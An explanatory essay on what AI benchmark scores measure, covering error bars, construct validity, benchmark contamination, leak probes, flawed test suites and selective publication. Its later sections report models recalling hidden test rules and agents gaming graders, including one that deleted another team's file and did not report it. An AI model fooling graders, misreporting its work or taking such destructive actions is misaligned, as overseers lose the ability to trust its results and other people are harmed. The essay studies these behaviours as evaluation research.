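# Benchmark scores and real-world capability in AI: memorisation, fluency, generalisation and self-correction

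## What does a benchmark score measure, and what do people infer from it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or jobs to carry out on a computer. Developers quote benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and buyers and governments use the scores to judge how capable AI has become. The same models often do less well in practical work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this difference the "evaluation gap". Its list of likely contributors includes outdated tests, questions that had appeared in the models' training data, and a narrow range of tasks. It is still unclear how big the gap is and what mostly causes it, and both questions are hard to make progress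 on without a fairly precise account of what a score is.

### From a question to a percentage

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 outside contributors. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone, one of a pair, embedded in the tendon sheet of a hummingbird's tail muscle. The two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how a question gets into the benchmark in their paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

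Each contributor supplied a question, the correct answer and a written rationale. The organisers then tried the question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that these models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these questions against a rubric and suggested improvements, and after a second round the organisers published 2,500. They also held back a private set to check later whether models do suspiciously well on the public questions.

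To test a model on Humanity's Last Exam, a program sends it each question with an instruction to reply with an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level. This program is part of the harness, the software around a model during a test, which includes its prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or spending. The harness here is minimal, but one for programming tasks might give the model a whole computer to work on. The grader is whatever decides that an answer counts as correct. Here it is another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives the question, the response and the official answer, with instructions to check whether the two answers match and not to attempt the problem. The published score is the percentage that match. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got 2.7%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, got 25.3%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage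 points on this benchmark in a single year.

Those percentages depended on more than the models' knowledge. The organisers acknowledge that the early scores were low partly by design, because they had thrown out the questions that models could answer. The answer key is also imperfect. Reviewers did not have to verify every solution, and when the organisers had people solve samples of 200 questions in full, they estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. Disputed answers are not necessarily wrong, but if half of them were, a model that got every question right would score about 92%.

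### Where the answers come from

A model goes through two broad stages of training before it is tested. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through a neural network and adjust its numbers, or weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word (strictly the next "token", which may be part of a word). The model reliably learns patterns that recur throughout the text, such as grammar and spelling, but facts that appear only once are harder to learn. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in a simplified setting that a pre-trained model's rate of false answers should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains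 no errors.

Post-training then makes this text predictor more useful. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences between answers or on an automatic check, which suits mathematics and code. Developers call the version with automatic checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

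Pre-training text comes from across the internet, where many benchmarks are public, so a model can get information about the answers from that text rather than through the ability being tested (contamination). Training also uses tasks with verifiable rewards, which have much the same form as benchmark items, since both consist of a question and an answer that a program can check.

### The score as an estimate

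Suppose a benchmark has n items, and a model gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The score p is the average of those ones and zeros. As a statement about these n items that is the end of the matter, but people usually want to know about questions that are not on the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles this by treating the items as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. That population is the test distribution, and the score estimates the model's expected correctness across it. The standard error, a measure of how far the luck of the draw tends to move the score, is

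SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 × SE to p + 1.96 × SE.

For GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam, p is 0.253 and n is 2,500. The standard error is 0.87 percentage points and the interval is 25.3% ± 1.7, which matches the margin published by the benchmark's builders. Scores on small benchmarks are much noisier. HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, has 164 items, so a score of 80% has an interval of about ± 6 points. The two percentages alone are not enough to say with confidence that a model at 84% is better than one at 80%. Comparing the models question by question helps, because the same questions tend to be hard for both, so much of the noise cancels.

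The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and often they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss all of them. On one such test, DROP, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, showed that the usual method typically gives error bars that are much too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, re-analyses a public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other are not statistically significant.

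Even a correct error bar accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam chose what to write, and a filter removed questions that the models of the time could answer. The questions are therefore not a random sample of those experts might ask, and the score generalises only to questions selected in the same way, which are unusually hard for models. Adding more of them would narrow the error bar without making the set more representative.

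### Four inferences from one number

People draw at least four different conclusions from a figure like 25.3%, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The most modest conclusion is about the same questions: if GPT-5 took this exam again, it would get about a quarter right. This assumes only that the model's answers don't vary much between runs. A slightly bolder conclusion is about similar questions, such as the next 2,500 from the same contributors under the same rules. *New Report* (2026), on statistical models for AI evaluation, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls accuracy on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider set of questions like them "generalized accuracy". The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions were chosen, so a difference between two models can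 be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on the wider set.

People also infer a named ability from a score, concluding, for example, that the model is good or bad at "reasoning". Social scientists call such an ability a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as one can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains what evidence for a construct might look like, using two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. The two should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with, say, a geography quiz. If all benchmarks correlate equally well with one another, the scores may reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks, and the label "mathematical" is not justified.

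Finally, people infer from a high score that a model will be useful at work, for example in a laboratory or a law office. The paper "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score on its benchmark would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Researchers at Princeton University made a related point about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. In comments to NIST in 2026, they argued that average accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should measure reliability as an objective in its own right.

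People easily confuse these conclusions in conversation. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding whether a claim is about a criterion, which can be observed directly (such as the pass rate on a given exam), or a construct (such as reasoning ability), before looking for evidence. This seems like good advice, if only because "the model scored 90% on a reasoning test" and "the model can reason" sound so similar.

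### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for psychological tests, such as tests of personality. Three of its parts matter most for AI benchmarks.

Content validity is how well the tasks cover the whole ability being tested. A mathematics test with only small whole numbers would have low content validity. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts later performance, for example whether the models that top a coding benchmark go on to fix more bugs in next year's software. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting in which people will use the model, including its vague requests and missing files. Getting the same result twice doesn't establish any of these. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can reproduce its score faithfully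 while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure.

In 2021 Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues published *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, which criticised the habit of treating a few influential datasets as measures of general progress. They wrote before chatbots became popular, but the objection applies at least as well to Humanity's Last Exam, whose name suggests a final test of ability.

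Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well benchmark builders have dealt with it since. They started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the phenomenon the benchmark is meant to capture, the task used to measure it, the scoring metric and the claims made from the results.

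Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they aimed to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against an answer key was by far the most common scoring method, and 81.3% used it at least in part. Only 53.4% of articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

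The choice of items was a recurring weakness. In 12.3% of cases, the builders used only datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of borrowing questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a benchmark built from them would leave out calculations with larger numbers, and a good score would not predict success with those.

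I would be wrong to read these figures as the share of benchmarks that mislead.

The review's findings describe what the articles report, and a builder who wrote nothing about validity may still have made a good test. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and their agreement was moderate on the 46 articles that two people reviewed (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Still, the review shows that a reader who wants to infer an ability from a score will often find that nobody has supplied the evidence for doing so.

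Validity also depends on what the score is claimed to measure. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics word problems, a fairly good measure of grade-school mathematics, apart from likely contamination. They are more doubtful when people treat the same score as a measure of "logical reasoning".

### Memory, generalisation and a well-turned answer

Suppose a model gives the right number of tendons for the hummingbird question. If it is reproducing the answer from a published copy of the question in its training data, this is memorisation, which means producing an answer by recalling a particular item or a close copy of it. If it learned the answer from an anatomy paper that describes the bone, it is recalling a fact, which is a legitimate way to pass a test of knowledge. It might also have worked out the number from what it had learned about related birds,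 which would be generalisation, or succeeding on tasks that differ from the training examples. That term is not very informative unless we specify how the tasks differ, because the difference can range from new numbers in a familiar problem to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

The grader marks all of these answers correct. Memory and generalisation are matters of degree even within a single answer, since a model may half-remember a similar problem, reuse its method and calculate the rest afresh. They also coexist within a single model, which can recite a famous poem word for word and write a grammatical sentence that nobody has written before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) describes benchmark scores as a mixture of memory and generalisation. In its small test of six older models, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when questions referred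 to their subjects indirectly, so the models kept most of their accuracy.

Fluency is how closely an output matches the form and wording of a good answer, whether or not it is correct. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which sounds like a real technical term but is wrong. Self-correction means detecting, locating and repairing an error in one's own work. Researchers call it "intrinsic" when the model gets no outside feedback, such as a failed program test. A benchmark that accepts one final answer per question gives almost no information about self-correction, because a model that fixed three mistakes before reaching the right answer gets the same mark as one that made none.

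### When a failed test misleads

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually produces when tired or distracted. The same distinction applies to models, so low scores take as much care to interpret as high ones.

Sometimes a model fails a task because of the format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues asked for structured output, such as the data format JSON, and a model that can answer the question may still get the brackets wrong. Sometimes a model has the ability but rarely shows it. The review cites work by Mary Phuong and colleagues, who ran repeated trials and found that the best results came from outputs the models were unlikely to produce. A single attempt would usually have missed that the models could do the tasks.

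The scoring rule can also hide how often a model is wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, which ordinary accuracy counts as a failure. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, so that the model could take the penalty for a wrong answer into account, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

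Evaluators therefore try to "elicit" capability by varying prompts and tools until a model does as well as it can, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) includes guidance on such experiments. Evaluators can take this too far, since they can blame any failure on the harness. Anyone who claims that a model has hidden competence should test this by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the model succeeds. Someone deciding whether to use a model mostly cares how well it performs under their own conditions, even if it could do better under others.

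### Three gaps

Arguments about benchmarks and real work often treat several differences as one. To separate them, we can imagine measuring the success of one model, with one harness, in four ways. The figures here are invented.

| | Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Score on the published items | 90 |
| B | Expected score on fresh items of the same kind | 80 |
| C | Expected score on real tasks, graded in the same way | 60 |
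| D | Share of real tasks whose results the people who need them would accept | 35 |

The whole distance from benchmark to useful work is A − D, or 55 points, and it splits into three parts:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

55 = 10 + 20 + 25

A − B is the exposure gap, the advantage a model has on the published items over new ones of the same kind. Memorised answers would show up in this gap. B − C is the shift gap, which arises when real tasks differ from benchmark items even though the grading stays the same. C − D is the grading gap, which arises, for instance, when a program passes all its automatic tests but is so hard to maintain that the team who asked for it rejects it.

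Inferences about the same items concern A, those about similar items concern B, and those about useful work concern D. "Reasoning" has no letter because it is a proposed explanation of the scores rather than another score.

B and C each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the equation holds whatever the numbers are and does not identify causes. If a developer trains a model on tasks made to resemble a benchmark, without the actual items, A and B may rise together while C stays the same, so the effect appears in the shift gap, where readers might not expect it. The size of each part also depends on the order of the steps. Changing the grader first, by asking people whether they would accept the model's answers to benchmark items, would probably change the three parts, although the total would still be 55.

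Any of the terms can be negative. A biologist's everyday questions are probably easier than questions selected because AI models failed them, so the shift gap on Humanity's Last Exam may well be negative. The grading gap is negative when strict grading rejects results that people would accept. The exposure gap can be negative by chance, because both of its terms are estimated from samples. With 500 published and 500 fresh items, the invented 10-point gap would have a 95% interval of about ± 4.4 points, and a true gap of one or two points could easily be measured as zero or less.

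## How can a score rise without the capability rising?

Developers usually raise a benchmark score by building a better model. They can also raise it, on purpose or by accident, without making the model more capable, and readers can't tell which happened from the published score alone. Leaked answers are the best-known cause. Other causes include faulty tests, training aimed at the benchmark, selective publication and agents that trick the grader.

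### Five kinds of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that there are at least five kinds of contamination, and that keeping the test secret deals with only one of them, the leaked exam paper that people tend to picture. The paper sorts the kinds by what the leaked information is about and when it reaches the model. This order is useful in practice because the usual remedy for each kind does not stop the next.

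A model's score can rise because its training data included the test, which is called direct contamination. This happens when a crawler collects a public web page containing a benchmark's questions and answers, and a developer trains on it. The remedy is to keep the test items private, or to search the training data for them and delete any matches. However, the usual search looks for runs of identical words, so it misses paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test items raised the score of a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

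A secret test can still suffer from derivative contamination, where the model has trained on the documents behind the questions. Suppose a hospital bases each of its private clinical genetics questions on a published case report. The case reports are on the web, so even though no question has leaked, the model may recall which gene went with which symptoms. Test builders can reduce this risk by checking where their material comes from and by writing questions that need several sources. Recall is fair if the test measures knowledge, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can work out a diagnosis from evidence.

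Checking the sources in a question doesn't rule out temporal contamination, where the model's training data includes an answer published after those sources. For example, an evaluator might show a model only what geneticists knew in 2020 and ask it to predict the cause of a disease that they explained in 2023. A model with training data from 2024 may have been trained on that explanation. To avoid this, the evaluator needs to use questions that were still unresolved when the model's training data ended.

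In distributional contamination, the model has seen so many problems with the same structure that it can reach the answer without the reasoning the test is supposed to measure. Using recently written questions doesn't prevent this, because they may follow an old template. Angulo and colleagues recommend changing names and numbers, or adding irrelevant details, and reporting scores on both the original and altered versions. They set no threshold for how big a difference matters, which seems right, because at some point a familiar pattern is just something the model has learned.

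Acquired contamination happens during the test, when a model that can use tools obtains the answers instead of working them out. Because the leak doesn't come from training, even new test items don't prevent it. Whoever runs the test therefore has to isolate it and read the transcripts afterwards.

These differences affect which of the three gaps a leak widens. Direct contamination widens the exposure gap because it raises the score only on the published items. Derivative, temporal and distributional contamination can raise the score on fresh items of the same kind just as much as on published ones. So an evaluator who writes 500 new questions in the old style, from similar sources, may find no exposure gap and wrongly conclude that the benchmark is clean.

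Published reports rarely contain enough information to show whether contamination raised a score. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read developers' system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations, and the final analysis covered 38 documents. About 5% fully reported their controls on direct contamination, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The coders often disagreed with each other (kappa between 0.00 and 0.35, depending on the question), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Developers may also have taken precautions without reporting them.

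### Catching a model reciting the test

Since few developers publish their training data, outsiders have to look for signs of leaked test questions in a model's output. One older method is to give the model the first half of a question and check whether it can supply the rest. Success suggests a leak, but a model can often predict much of the second half from the first. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, used a probe that avoids this problem. They applied it to base models, which have had no post-training and simply continue the text they receive.

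Qin and colleagues gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered, when a test harness would normally stop it. Because base models tend to continue in the same format, the model wrote more questions with answers. The researchers compared these with the rest of the benchmark's test set, leaving out anything that had appeared in the prompt. Some of the models had written out real test questions, whereas one would expect a model that had never seen the test to make up new ones.

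An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question, all of its options or accompanying text, and the official answer. Capitalisation and spacing may differ. A paraphrase doesn't count, and neither does a working program that differs from the benchmark's own solution. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered problem 66 of the programming benchmark HumanEval and then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions. It also reproduced a typo from the original, "examble". This is very hard to explain without exposure to the test set.

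Qin and colleagues ran four base models on 20 benchmarks. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level ones. The models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced nothing from either. To work out how much the leaked items contributed to each score, the researchers rescored each model with those items marked wrong and the total number of items unchanged.

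| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE loses 16.6 points and goes from first of the four to last.

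That rescoring is harsh because it gives a model no credit for leaked items, some of which it might have solved anyway. If the probe caught every leak, the new score would be a lower bound on what the model would have scored without leaks, possibly a very low one. On HumanEval, ERNIE falls from 100% to 3.66%, but only six of the 164 problems still counted, and it solved all six. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it falls from 91% to 17%, but it solved roughly 86% of the items that had not leaked, which were about a fifth of the total.

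The same calculation (the rescored figure divided by the share of items that didn't leak), applied to all 20 benchmarks, gives ERNIE an average of about 84% on the items the probe did not catch. That would still put it ahead of the other three models, so its fall from first to last is due in large part to how the rescoring treats leaked items.

The leaks may still have mattered, because the probe misses some. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but more tests, and its official solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% together with the official solution, so most of those items kept their marks. Undetected leaks raise the rescored figure, so it is a lower bound only with respect to the leaks the probe found. ERNIE's score without any leaks could lie anywhere in a wide range, but the study does establish that the 85.17 shouldn't be taken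 at face value.

A few of the matches arise without memorisation. WinoGrande, a test of commonsense, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can often produce the other. For each of the four models, 13–14% of WinoGrande counted as leaked, which accounts for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model lost.

### Rules that nobody gave the model

Qin and colleagues also looked for leaks in a finished agent, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents jobs to do on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. One job is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although they appear nowhere in the task.

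A model that knows about choirs could guess sensible ranges, so one such case doesn't prove much, and a comparison with an older model is more useful. During normal work, a language model judge found at least one unstated test rule in Kimi K3.1 Pro's output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3. These are candidates from a single attempt at each task, and some are probably good guesses.

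The strongest evidence comes from Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker's report, which this work set out to replicate. They found that Kimi K3.1's output presented hidden rules as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, while Kimi K3's never did. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the rule. A model that was only good at guessing what a sensible tester would want should have followed the edit.

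### A leak made on purpose

None of this shows how many points a leak adds, because outsiders don't know how the same model would have scored without it. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, avoided this problem by creating a leak themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), to memorise 200 public items from the science benchmark SciQ. They then compared it with GPT-4o mini, a much stronger OpenAI model, on those items and on 100 fresh ones.

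| Model | 200 memorised items | 100 fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before the extra training | 62.5% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after it | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

On the memorised items, the tiny model beats GPT-4o mini by more than 15 points, and on the fresh items it comes second. The untrained model also scores about 10 points lower on the fresh set, so those questions may be harder. Apartsin and Aperstein subtract that difference from the trained model's 26-point drop and attribute the remaining 16 points to memorisation.

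The table also shows that the extra training raised the small model's score by 37.5 points on the memorised items and by 21 points on the fresh ones. More than half of the gain therefore carried over to questions the model had not seen, even though the leak was designed to produce pure memorisation. This may be because the model learned the question format along with some science. GPT-4o mini's lead of 81 to 74 on the fresh items could be due to chance, since there were only 100 of them. The experiment is good evidence that a leak can create a large false lead, but weaker evidence about which of the two models is better at SciQ questions.

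### When the tests are faulty

SWE-bench Verified had both leaks and faulty tests, and their effects combined. Its 500 problems come from real issues, such as bug reports, in open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had screened an earlier version for unfair problems. Developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they announced new models.

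OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for a strong model, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500.

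Most of these flaws lower scores. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI found tests that require unstated details like this in 35.5% of the audited problems. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the description.

The same flaws can reward a model that remembers the original fix. If it saw the name `get_annotation` in training, it can pass where a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and in its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

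To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, over 15 turns, and try to draw out details they could know only from training. The three were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each reproduced the official fix, or exact details of it, for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the problem's identification code.

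OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model could recite or how many points this added. A simpler argument for retiring the benchmark is that it had little left to measure. A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

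OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks but draws them from software projects in much the same way. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Someone who had separately audited the whole set judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, according to a comment under the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

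Models can pass some of the tasks that OpenAI considers broken. If that 30% of the benchmark were impossible, no model could score above 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, which lets an incomplete fix pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault that human reviewers chose most often. Models may also have guessed or remembered what the overly strict tests required. The audit doesn't separate these explanations, which have very different implications for how good the models are.

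*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, leak checks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful for SWE-bench Pro, because it would show whether the jump from 23% to 80% also happened on the cleaner tasks.

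### Training for the test

A score can stop reflecting capability even when the tests are sound and nothing has leaked. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once a central bank tries to use them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

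For benchmarks, the mechanism is fairly simple. Write a model's score as

S = C + E

where C is the capability that the benchmark is meant to measure and E is everything else that affects the score, such as familiarity with the question format. Suppose that C and E vary independently across models and follow normal distributions. If one model scores d points higher than another, the expected difference in capability is then

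d × Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(E))

where Var means variance, a measure of how much something differs from model to model. With a variance of 80 for C and 20 for E, a ten-point lead predicts eight points of capability. Now suppose that some developers start working on E, because it is cheaper to improve, and its variance rises to 80. The same ten-point lead now predicts only five points. The benchmark and its items haven't changed at all.

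Benchmark-targeted training, or benchmaxxing, is one way to work on E. A developer might generate thousands of problems in the style of a benchmark, drill the model in the answer format, and reward whatever is likely to score well, including guessing instead of leaving blanks. Qin and colleagues distinguish benchmaxxing from what they call benchleaking because no real test items enter the training data.

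Some of this training also improves C. A model that practises fixing thousands of bugs will probably get better at fixing bugs, and if a benchmark covered everything people want from a programmer, training for it would also prepare the model for the job. The problem lies in what the benchmark leaves out, so the effect appears in the shift gap and a check for leaked items won't detect it.

It is hard for outsiders to prove that a developer has done this. One kind of evidence is a drop in the score after small changes to familiar tasks, as on the coding benchmark MaxxBench. Another is odd behaviour, such as that described in LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, which covers 2,544 runs of Kimi K3 on biology tasks. The model kept referring to a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and much of its reasoning was about what whoever wrote the test might want. Its results on the biology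 tasks were mostly close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, although its coding scores were on a par with those of GPT-5.6, a stronger model.

LatchBio, a biology software company, interprets this as a sign of benchmark-targeted training, and it may be right. But reinforcement learning always involves some kind of grader, so a model could learn to focus on graders from ordinary training on checkable tasks. A model can also be better at programming than at biology. The focus on graders is the more informative of the two observations, but settling the question would require access to the training data.

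### Publishing the best of many

Luck can raise a published score too, if a developer tests many versions of a model and reports only the best result. Suppose that N versions all have the same true score μ, and that chance moves each measured score independently, with standard error σ. The highest of the N scores will on average be

E[max] = μ + c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Its value is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. The inflation grows quickly at first and then slows down, so most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen versions.

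On HumanEval, σ is about 3.1 percentage points for a model with a true score of 80%. The highest score among ten equally good versions would average 84.8%. In practice the inflation should be smaller, because all ten versions answer the same questions and their scores are therefore correlated. If the correlation between any two versions' scores is ρ, σ in the formula is replaced by σ√(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the highest score averages 83.4%, so selection alone still adds more than three points. An ordinary error bar around that score wouldn't reveal the inflation, because it is calculated as if the developer had run only one test.

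In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of selection was possible on Chatbot Arena, an influential public leaderboard. Visitors to the site see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. Some developers could test several private versions and choose which one to make public. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good, and each rating had a standard error of five points, the highest rating would on average have been ten points too high.

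Picking the best version is a normal part of developing a product, and the 27 versions presumably differed in quality, so the winner's higher rating was partly deserved. If the developer releases the same version it tested, and the site keeps collecting votes on it, the lucky part of the rating gradually disappears. On a fixed benchmark, running the winner again on the same questions reproduces most of the same luck. Developers can correct for this by choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

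### Agents that game the grader

An agent can also get a high score by interfering with how the grader judges its work. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination because the agent changes how its answer is scored, without gaining any information about the correct answer. Keeping the questions secret therefore does not prevent it, and the evaluator has to build a better grader.

Researchers usually call this reward hacking. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check, so if fooling the check is easier than doing the task, training can reinforce that instead. The effect on a score is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose an agent honestly completes a share s of its tasks, and on the rest it fools the grader with probability g. Its measured score is

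s + (1 − s) × g

An agent that completes 60% of the tasks (s) and fools the grader on 50% of the rest (g) scores 80%, the same as a more capable agent that completes 80% and never fools the grader. The two would still look equal on real tasks with the same weak grader. The difference would appear in the grading gap once the people who asked for the work looked at it.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато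 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Gray Swan's own page lists Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is much less certain than the difference between either rate and 50.9%. The rates also don't translate directly into inflated benchmark scores, because Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure cheating. Another benchmark may offer fewer opportunities to cheat or catch more of the attempts. "Cheating" also covers more than fooling a grader. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this, though a grader that checked only the free space would have passed it.

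## How do altered test questions separate memory from generalisation?

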